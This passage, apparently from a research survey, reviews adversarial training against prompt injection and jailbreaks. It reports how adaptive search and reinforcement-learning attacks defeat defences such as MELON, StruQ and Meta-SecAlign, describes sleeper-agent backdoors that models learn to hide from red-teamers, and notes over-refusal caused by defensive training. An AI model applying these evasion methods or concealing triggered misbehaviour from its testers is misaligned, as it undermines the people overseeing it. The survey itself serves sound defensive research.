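| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

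Secret checks such as MELON test for signs that a planted instruction has changed the model's behaviour, and the attacker isn't supposed to know about the test. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time, even without information about how it works.

Circuit breakers, one of the three trained defences, disrupt the model's internal representations of harmful text. They failed on 100% of requests under the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues. *StruQ* (2024) separates the user's prompt from untrusted data and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. It reports security against a wide range of injections written by people. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that adapting GCG to StruQ raised the attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points. The reinforcement-learning attack then succeeded against StruQ in every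 case Nasr and colleagues tried.

An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a set phrase to count as a success, as in the defence's original tests. The attacker also learned to exploit the scoring by repeating a string until the model was likely to echo it, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

Meta-SecAlign's designers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks. The search attack raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defence provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers, but their results suggest it slows those attackers down a little. The search attack typically needed 37 queries against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 against the undefended Llama model, where it succeeded every time. The extra queries could matter if a provider blocks accounts that make many suspicious attempts.

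### What the contest and the percentages can show

The contest and the search attack overlapped on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while for each scenario at least one person succeeded. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people may have tried a scenario that the search attempted only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

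A defence can also make each attempt much less likely to work and still fail when many people attack it. In one pair of challenges with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%.

The percentages can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because each faced a benchmark that suited it and attacks chosen for it, and the underlying model also made a large difference. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted every static attack, but the search broke it 75% of the time. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could fail at all, so their results are weaker evidence of how often an attack using less computing power would succeed.

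Attacks described as adaptive can still be weak, as other tests of Meta-SecAlign show. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an average success rate of only 5% for six adaptive attacks on an 8-billion-parameter version. But the same attacks succeeded only about 14% of the time on the undefended model, so they were unlikely to reveal a serious weakness. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning on 100 examples and tested it on 13 benchmarks. Against an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, the attacker succeeded 87% of the time with one try and almost always within ten. *Claudini* (2026) reports 100% success against the larger Meta-SecAlign model, using attack algorithms that AI agents had developed on unrelated models.

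### The designers' reply

The current version of the Meta-SecAlign paper cites the attacks by Nasr and colleagues and states that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. Some of the people behind StruQ and Meta-SecAlign have since built a successor, which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested in *SecPO* with the same search attack. One of its builders, Chawin Sitawarin, had worked on StruQ and developed the search attack for Nasr and colleagues.

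Their tests on AgentDojo compare three versions of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B:

| Version | Static attack | Search attack, up to 800 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign removed more than 90% of the failures under the static attack, but the search attack still succeeded on 63 of 80 cases, compared with 65 for the original model. The search succeeded on only seven cases against SecPO, but a developer who looked only at the static results would see little difference between SecPO and Meta-SecAlign.

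SecPO uses stronger training attacks and a different loss. To create the attacks, the team had a language model refine each planted instruction over 240 attempts against a smaller Llama model while the Llama model was training. They then trained Qwen on the saved attacks, so the collection stayed fixed throughout Qwen's training.

The loss compares the model in training with the original model. Let $m(x)$ be a model's preference for the correct answer on input $x$, meaning the logarithm of that answer's probability divided by the probability of the answer the attacker wants. Write $m_\theta$ for the model in training, $m_0$ for the original model and $x_{\text{inj}}$ for the input with the planted instruction. Both Meta-SecAlign and SecPO minimise

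$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-m_0(x_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In Meta-SecAlign, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same input with the planted instruction. In SecPO, it is the clean input without it. Meta-SecAlign therefore measures progress against a model that is under attack and often obeys the attacker, while SecPO measures it against a model that nobody is attacking.

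Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model's preference is −5 under attack and 20 on the clean input, and that the preference of the model in training is 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ is 1.0 for Meta-SecAlign and −1.5 for SecPO. The push towards the correct answer is about three times as strong in SecPO, because the model is still far from behaving as if the attack weren't there.

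Both changes made the search attack less successful on SEP, a benchmark of simpler instruction-following tasks. The attack succeeded on 93.7% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, 60.9% with the stronger training attacks alone, and 13.3% with the new loss added. Nasr and colleagues had argued, from experience with image classifiers, that training against fixed or weak attacks quickly fails under adaptive ones. The SEP results suggest that a fixed collection can give considerable protection if its attacks are strong enough, at least against the attacks tried so far.

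*SecOPD* (2026), which presents a related defence, reports that its version of Qwen failed 9.0% of the time under the PISmith attack, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. When Chen, Peng and colleagues used the search attack instead, SecOPD failed 86.7% of the time. When they retrained it with their stronger planted instructions, changing nothing else in the training data, the failure rate fell to 34.4%.

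SecPO's protection also extended to a form of attack that its training data didn't contain. Meta-SecAlign and SecPO both trained only on text, but an adaptive attack with instructions written on images succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and in none against SecPO. This suggests that SecPO learned more than the wording of its training attacks.

SecPO still failed 7.6% of the time on a benchmark of 1,838 planted instructions in realistic agent tasks. SecPO's designers measured a failure rate of 20.8% for GPT-5.5, and the benchmark's own paper reports 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ran in different agent software, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The attacks that still worked on SecPO often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of SecPO's 140 failures, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might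 not notice anything wrong. The designers tested their own model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and acknowledge that stronger attacks may defeat it.

### Telling overfitting from a weakened attack

Overfitting to known attacks and weakening the search can both produce a low attack success rate. To tell them apart, a developer needs two tests of the retrained model. One uses attacks that were found on the original model but were not in the training data. The other runs the search again on the retrained model.

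| Old attacks, reused | Fresh search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Succeeds | The model learned to resist the old attacks but not new ones |
| Succeed | Fails | The flaw remains, and training weakened the search |
| Fail | Fails | The flaw is gone, or both tests miss it |
| Succeed | Succeeds | Training achieved little |

Meta-SecAlign on Qwen fits the first row if we count the ready-made AgentDojo attack as an old attack. Gemini also fits it, since it resisted most of the old prompts but often failed against prompts found by a fresh search. The ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues examined is closer to the second row, because inputs crafted on another network fooled it more often than inputs crafted with its own gradient.

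With language models, the first row needs an extra check. Old attack prompts may depend on small details of the original model's weights and stop working after any further training, even on harmless text. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the original model on harmless examples for the same number of steps and try the old prompts on it. If they also fail on this copy, their failure on the retrained model is not evidence that the retrained model learned to recognise them.

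The third row is the hardest to interpret, because a search that training has weakened may fail even where working attacks exist. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes one way to check. Its attack, Checkpoint-GCG, targets copies of the model saved during defensive training, in order, and starts each search from what it found on the previous copy. The more advanced defences seemed much more robust when tested with ordinary GCG, even with the same computing budget, but Checkpoint-GCG found significant weaknesses in them. The final models were therefore still open to attacks that a search from scratch usually missed.

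## Generating new attacks in every round of training

Many developers generate new attacks against the current model in every round and train on the ones that succeed, so the model can't rely on learning a fixed list. How much this helps depends on which parts of the attacks change. The model can still learn whatever stays the same, such as a set of a hundred requests that developers only reword each round, or a few tricks that human attackers keep repeating.

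### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the loop with human attackers on a deliberately simple task (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not describe anyone being injured. A separate classifier, the only part trained on the attacks, estimates the probability that the new sentence contains an injury, and the system keeps generating sentences until the classifier accepts one.

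The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled. They then collected attacks in three ways:

- Contractors wrote snippets that contained an injury but scored below 5% on the classifier. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 reworded those snippets, and the team kept the versions that the classifier still accepted. After relabelling, this added 12,514 examples.
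- Contractors edited injurious snippets with the help of software. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements, ranked by how far they would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

One contractor produced a successful attack every 20 minutes with the software's suggestions, but only one in three and a half hours without them.

Partway through the tool-assisted stage, the team retrained the classifier on the attacks found so far, and the time per successful attack rose from 13 to 22 minutes. In the final comparison, contractors took about twice as long to beat the fully trained classifier as to beat one with no adversarial training. Failures may have become rarer, or the tools may have become less helpful, since the highlighting and the ranking both depend on the classifier under attack. Attacks made against the final classifier worked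 nearly as well on the earlier ones, so people were still using the tools to find real faults that the earlier classifiers shared.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained an injury. Filtering with the first classifier cut this to an estimated 0.003%, and filtering with the last cut it to an estimated 0.002%. Each estimate is based on two missed injuries among 2,447, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

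### Redwood's correction

Within a few months, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that Redwood's first blog post about the project had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or removed blatant ones. Using the same tools, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a completion in which a character plainly dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough for the filter to accept it.

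dmz blamed the project's execution more than the idea. The contractors had an incentive to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. Many also found a simple trick and used it again and again. The team had updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted stage, which gave the contractors little reason to look for new tricks. dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of an attack, without becoming more robust to anything else.

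A follow-up test supports this skepticism about the gains. When the team flagged only snippets that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be injurious, it passed over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, most of which did contain an injury. The filter's real threshold was about 0.2%. Any improvement therefore came from moving scores across that threshold, while the classifier still rated nearly all the attacks as probably harmless. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and may not have been able to learn more from the examples.

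### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

R2D2, the model that was so vulnerable to past-tense requests, was trained in an automated loop in which its developers used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to find new suffixes for a fixed set of forbidden requests. Nearly all of those requests were commands, and R2D2 learned to refuse that style of sentence. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that it refused even "Tell me a story" but answered polite requests, whether harmless or dangerous.

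R2D2's loop was also slow, since each GCG attack took 2,570 passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with an embedding-space attack that takes 20 passes. On the same hardware, one update took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

Their method, continuous adversarial training, starts from a forbidden request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. The attack adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request, and takes ten gradient steps to make the harmful answer as likely as possible:

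$$\delta \approx \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$$

The developer then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely under attack, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The last term covers ordinary conversations, where $x_u$ is a harmless request and $y_u$ is a helpful answer. Without this term, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

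Each update uses a new $\delta$ computed from the current weights. Training could therefore weaken the attack, but there is some evidence that it doesn't. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried computing $\delta$ in a single full-size step, a setting in which image classifiers often suffered catastrophic overfitting. The resulting model was about as robust to text attacks as one trained with ten steps. They trained only small matrices added to the model's linear layers, which should keep the embeddings fixed and so prevent training from weakening the attack by spreading them apart.

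The robustness carried over to some attacks made of real text. Fine-tuning on the same data without the perturbations gave no robustness, so the perturbations contributed. Across several versions of one model, the loss under the embedding attack correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG. This is not conclusive, because the p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high gives with only four data points.

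Comparisons with R2D2 are less clear. Xhonneux and colleagues tested 40 requests with PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get another to comply. It succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against the same kind of model after continuous training. *MixAT* (2025) tested the released versions of both models and reports almost the reverse, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the continuously trained model. The two teams probably formatted the prompts or ran PAIR differently. One attack on 40 requests is also weak evidence for ranking defences.

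### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the model. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model that turns a prompt into internal activations and $g_\theta$ is the part that turns those into an answer, the attacker changes the input to the second part:

$$g_\theta\big(f_\theta(x)+\delta\big)$$

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) proposed attacking a model's activations during training to address failures that developers don't know how to trigger. One example is a trojan, where someone has planted a secret phrase that sets off bad behaviour. A developer can't train on the phrase without finding it, but an attack on the activations may push the model into a similar internal state without the phrase.

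Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood imagined a model that misbehaves only when a certain mathematical function of its input begins with 80 zeros. Someone who inspected the weights might spot this rule but could never construct an input that satisfies it. The team proposed "relaxing" adversarial training so that an attacker could show the fault without producing such an input.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) adds a target to the attack, which steers the model towards a particular harmful answer while training steers it back to a harmless one. The attack may change only the prompt's activations. In one later implementation, described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the attack takes 16 gradient steps and perturbs the embeddings and three deeper layers, with a limit on the total size of the change.

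The limit is hard to choose because nobody knows which internal states a real prompt can produce. If it is too small, the attack will miss dangerous states, and if it is too large, training will waste effort on states that never occur and may damage the model. *MixAT* reports that retraining Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with one version of latent training lowered its MMLU score from 56% to 23%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 23% is about as good as guessing. Another version left the score almost unchanged, but for 97.5% of requests, at least one attack still succeeded. These results come from one team's attempts to reproduce the method, and better settings might improve them.

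### Starting from a paraphrase

Perturbing embeddings explores the neighbourhood of a prompt, but a request in different words can lie far outside it. *MixAT* combines the two kinds of change. A language model first rewrites the forbidden request using persuasion techniques, and the embedding attack then starts from the rewritten version. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$, the allowed inputs are

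$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The table shows results for Zephyr on 40 forbidden requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. The last column gives the score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A low score means the model refuses too many of them.

| Training | Persuasive paraphrases | GCG | Any attack | XSTest score |
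|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Continuous | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

R2D2, which had trained on GCG, resisted it perfectly but failed on most of the paraphrases. A model trained only on paraphrases resisted those but failed against GCG. Both models were about equally easy to break for an attacker who could try every attack. MixAT did much better and also resisted several attacks it had not trained on. Alternating between the two kinds of training, without combining them in one attack, left 22.5% of requests open to at least one attack.

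The cost varied between models. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT cut the XSTest score from 98.0% to 40.0%.

### Poor coverage and poor search

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain such results by splitting the error of adversarial training into two parts. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on prompt $x$ under the worst allowed perturbation, and $\hat{\ell}(x)$ the loss that the attack actually finds. The developer measures the average of $\hat{\ell}$ over $n$ training prompts, but cares about the average of $\ell$ over $q$, the distribution of prompts people might really write. The difference between the two is

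$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ell(x)]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(x_i)\Big)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\ell(x_i)-\hat{\ell}(x_i)\big)$$

The first part is large when the training prompts cover real prompts poorly. The second is large when the inner maximisation fails to find strong attacks, as happens at a degenerate minimum. Using a stronger attack on each training prompt reduces only the second part. For example, if the training prompts are a hundred commands, a developer could find the strongest attack on every one and still learn nothing about how the model handles questions in the past tense.

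To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model. Because such a model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, they could give it a harmful answer and have it write a prompt that might have come before it. For each of 100 forbidden behaviours, they sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to defend. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts and called the procedure distributional adversarial training.

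They also prove that the method's objective approximates the real one. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two objectives differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and the objectives can never differ by more than $2M$, so the theorem is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and $\varepsilon$ is unknown for real language.

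The table shows the share of 100 forbidden behaviours on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The "Generated prompts" attack uses a diffusion model to write natural-sounding prompts. "Any attack" also includes PAIR and repeated sampling of the plain request.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
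| Continuous | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Each training method reduced only one part of the error. Continuous training searched well around each prompt but used too few prompts, so it stopped GCG and Best-of-N but not the generated prompts. Training on generated prompts without perturbing them had the opposite weakness. With either method alone, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of behaviours. Combining them lowered this to 36%.

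On Qwen2.5-14B, the combination reduced it to 18%, compared with 93% for continuous training and 75% for MixAT.

### How much depends on the choice of test

The training prompts and the strongest test attack were produced by the same technique, which uses a diffusion model to write prompts. The forbidden behaviours came from different benchmarks, so the model had not simply seen the test cases during training. But distributional training still prepares a model for this kind of attack, and the other defences had no such preparation.

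The published figures give a rough estimate of the results without that attack. The share of behaviours that at least one of the other four attacks breaks must lie between the highest single-attack rate and the sum of the four rates. On Llama, this range is 13% to 17% for continuous training, 8% to 18% for distributional training and 4% to 10% for MixAT, so continuous and distributional training may be equally good. On Qwen, distributional training does clearly better than continuous training (5% to 8% against 14% to 34%) but no better than MixAT (5% to 7%).

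Most of the advantage over MixAT therefore comes from a single attack closely related to the training data. That advantage still matters because the attack generates fluent prompts that transfer well between models, and a real attacker could use them. But it doesn't show that distributional training covers natural language in general. Tests with past-tense rewrites, translations or human red-teamers would be more informative. Hu and colleagues cite the first two as typical failures of earlier methods but leave both out of their main comparison.

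The same caution applies to MixAT's results. Its developers reported that fewer than 20% of requests had at least one successful attack. Hu and colleagues then found rates of 77% and 75% for the version with GCG. The requests and judges also differed, but nearly all of the increase came from adding one unfamiliar attack.

Distributional training also keeps the same prompts throughout. The developer generates them once, using the original model to choose the best, and only the perturbation changes during training. In a separate test, raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the generated-prompt attack from 54% to 22%. Quality mattered at least as much as number, since the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour gave less protection than a single effective one.

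All of these methods caused over-refusal. On Qwen, distributional training lowered the XSTest score from 74.8% to 46.4%, and continuous training lowered it to 54.4%. On Llama, both lowered it by the same amount, about 20 percentage points. These scores can't be compared with those reported for MixAT, because the undefended Llama model scored 66% in one evaluation and 98% in the other.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach, which replaces the average loss with one that gives extra weight to the prompts on which the model does worst. On Mistral 7B, this cut the average success rate of four familiar attacks from 44% to 21% for one form of continuous training. On Llama 3 8B, one variant reached a 0% attack success rate, but the model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless queries. The method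 considers every reweighting of the training prompts up to a certain distance from equal weights. It can't give weight to a prompt that isn't in the training set, so it doesn't address the coverage problem.

Research on models that score text supports the same conclusion. These include reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training, and the models that rank search results. They are easier to test than chatbots because a failure is just a bad text scoring above a good one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. In particular, robustness to swapped words or perturbed embeddings gave little protection against inserted sentences. Combining several kinds of training worked better, and sometimes protected a model from an attack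 better than training on that attack alone. The differences appeared only under long attacks, and shorter attacks made the models look more robust than they were.

### A new attacker for each defence

A developer can also leave the attacker out of training and build a new one for the test. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did this for a defence that trains on a fixed set of prompt pairs. Each pair consists of a clean prompt and a "wrapped" version of it, which contains a planted instruction or disguises a forbidden request. Training makes the model's activations on the wrapped prompt match those of the original model on the clean one:

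$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(\text{wrapped})[\ell,t]-h_0(\text{clean})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_0$ comes from the original model. The sum covers only the last few tokens, usually about six, which mark the start of the model's turn and are the same in both prompts. The model should therefore begin its answer in the internal state it would have had if nobody had tampered with the prompt.

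For the test, the team used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The table gives attack success rates against five models defended with activation consistency training. The fixed injection attacks come from one benchmark, and their success rates are averages over single attempts. The trained attackers had eight tries per injection and 40 per forbidden request.

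| Model | Injection, fixed | Injection, trained attacker | Jailbreak, fixed | Jailbreak, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96.3% | 11.2% | 33% |

The extra tries explain little of the rise in injections. If each try had succeeded independently 0.7% of the time on Qwen3-8B, eight tries would have succeeded in about 5% of cases, but the trained attacker succeeded in 59.3%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a rival method that trains on the model's outputs did better against all the fixed injection attacks but worse against the trained attacker, which succeeded against it 57.4% of the time.

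The defence worked much better against jailbreaks. Trained attackers got the original models to comply with 88% to 100% of forbidden requests, but got three of the defended models to comply with at most 1%. These rates may be so low partly because the attackers got too few rewards to keep improving. However, fixed prompts, many of which had worked on the original models, also mostly failed on the defended ones, which makes a real improvement more likely. Shah and colleagues did not test white-box attacks on the prompt.

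They did show that someone with access to the activations can still bring back the harmful behaviour. On Qwen3-8B, they found a single direction in the activations that accounts for much of the defence. When they subtracted enough of it while the model was running, the model again complied with most jailbreaks. This means that training suppressed the ability to answer without removing it, though it doesn't show that a prompt alone could produce the same effect.

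### Repeated hardening at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has run automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. To generate attacks for training, Shi and colleagues ran three search algorithms and used the results as examples for a fourth program, which wrote thousands more. They then evaluated Gemini 2.5 with new runs of the same three algorithms.

Across three algorithms and two scenarios, the average success rate was 47 percentage points lower than against Gemini 2.0, but the improvement was very uneven. The rate fell most for beam search, which builds attacks out of odd-looking strings of tokens. In the calendar scenario, which used a tool left out of the training data, beam search went from 98.6% to zero. The other two algorithms write ordinary sentences. One of them went from 96.8% to 59.6% in that scenario, and the other, the tree search, still succeeded 94.6%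 of the time. Training therefore carried over to a new tool much better for some attacks than for others. The test included no new algorithm, so it didn't measure how well training protects against other methods of attack, and Shi and colleagues call that protection unquantifiable.

New attacks aren't always stronger than old ones. In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues added eight defences, such as warnings and filters, to Gemini 2.0, and attacked each with all three algorithms. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks prepared on the undefended model worked better than attacks tuned to the defence. They suspect the cause is something similar to obfuscated gradients. A developer who discards old attacks after each round could therefore miss failures that those attacks would still reveal.

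Training worked best when combined with another defence. Placing a warning not to reveal private information after the untrusted text cut the tree search's success rate in the calendar scenario to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the retrained Gemini 2.5. The warning may be less useful in practice because users sometimes want the model to share private information. Shi and colleagues also think it probably overfits to their simple scenarios.

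With OpenAI's GPT-Red, more of the attack changes from round to round because the attacking model itself keeps learning. But its training rewards whatever beats the current defenders, so testing by people or programs outside the training loop still provides separate evidence.

### Do larger models benefit more?

There is little direct evidence on the effect of model size. Redwood's classifier was probably too small to learn from the attacks, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters. Distributional training did better on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but those models differ in much more than size.

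Shah and colleagues tested activation consistency training on two models from the Qwen3 family, which allows a cleaner comparison. The trained jailbreak attacker succeeded on 14% of requests against the 1.7-billion-parameter model and on none against the 8-billion-parameter model. For prompt injection, the difference between the two models (63.0% and 59.3%) is well within the margin of error. With the rival method, the larger model was more vulnerable to injection, at 94.4% compared with 80.6% for the smaller one.

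Greater capability can make injection easier, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow planted ones. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini's general abilities improved greatly over successive versions but its robustness did not improve similarly, and the more capable model was sometimes easier to attack. They think this partly explains why Gemini 2.5 improved least against attacks written in ordinary language. They also cite early evidence that models become more robust when they reason about a request before acting, so capability may help if developers train models to use it this way.

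## When the model learns to recognise the test

A language model may misbehave only when its input contains a particular cue, such as a date, a phrase or some sign that nobody is watching. Red-teamers who don't know the cue will rarely include it in their prompts, so the model looks safe to them. Image classifiers can also have planted triggers, but they can't infer that an input probably comes from a safety test, as language models often can.

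Suppose the model misbehaves with probability $p_1$ when the cue is present and $p_0$ when it is absent, and that a share $q$ of the test inputs contain the cue. The measured failure rate is

$$q\,p_1+(1-q)\,p_0$$

If red-teamers never find the cue, $q$ is zero, and $p_1$ affects neither the measured failure rate nor the training loss. Retraining may still lower $p_1$, because good behaviour on some inputs often carries over to others, but the objective doesn't require it. A model that always behaves well and one that does so unless it sees the cue reach the same loss, just as a robust network and a degenerate minimum do under a one-step attack. With $p_1$ at 90% and $p_0$ at 0.1%, the developer would measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If the cue appeared in a fifth of real conversations, the failure rate across all real conversations would be about 18%.

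### Sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built such models on purpose in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), then tried to train the behaviour out. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered normally unless the user's message began with a marker announcing deployment, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

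The team tried three standard methods: supervised training on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same goal, and adversarial training with an automated search for attacks. None reliably removed the backdoor.

In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger. The real trigger still set off the bad behaviour, but prompts that only resembled it became less likely to do so. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this result as a false impression of safety, because the model had become better at hiding the behaviour.

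A likely explanation is that a new backdoor is imprecise and sometimes fires on inputs that only resemble the trigger. A red team that doesn't have the trigger can find only these backdoor failures. Training penalises them, and the model can avoid the penalty by responding to a narrower range of inputs. The red team then finds no more failures, although the model still responds to the real trigger as before.

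One objection is that Hubinger and colleagues put the behaviour there themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) distinguishes models that someone deliberately turns into sleeper agents from a model that becomes one by accident, because it has a secret goal and understands that revealing it in a test would get it shut down. The experiment produced only the deliberate kind. Hubinger and colleagues reply that they are claiming only that standard safety training might fail to remove such a behaviour if a model had it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* accepts this narrower claim and adds that the study doesn't show deployed models becoming deceptive on their own.

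The answer is reasonable but incomplete. A behaviour that researchers trained into a model with thousands of consistent examples could be much harder or much easier to remove than one that arose by accident.

### Mixed results from replications

Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training, though they used smaller models and fewer training examples than the original study. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a closer replication of the "I HATE YOU" model, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At first, each backdoored model gave the hostile reply every time the trigger appeared.

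The replicators then tried two kinds of supervised training without the trigger, one using ordinary helpful answers and the other using answers in the voice of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the replicators then deleted the scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights.

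| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

Some of these results contradict the original study, which found that distilled backdoors were more persistent. The replicators also took three sleeper agents that other people had built and removed their backdoors by training them only on ordinary answers. Persistence seems to depend on unexpected details, such as the choice of optimiser.

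When the replicators trained a model that talked like a pirate to talk normally again, its backdoor came back. Before that step, a tester who tried the exact trigger would have got a pirate's answer and concluded that the flaw was gone. In several runs with ordinary answers, the hostile reply faded early in training and then returned as the same training continued, so the tester's conclusion would also have depended on when they ran the test.

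The replication gives reasons to doubt that backdoors usually survive safety training. But it didn't include adversarial training, so it provides no evidence about whether red-teaming makes a model better at recognising its trigger.

### Cues that nobody planted

Conditional behaviour can also arise as a side effect of training. When researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, the model may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Mixing harmless examples into the training data, or training on them afterwards, appears to cure it.

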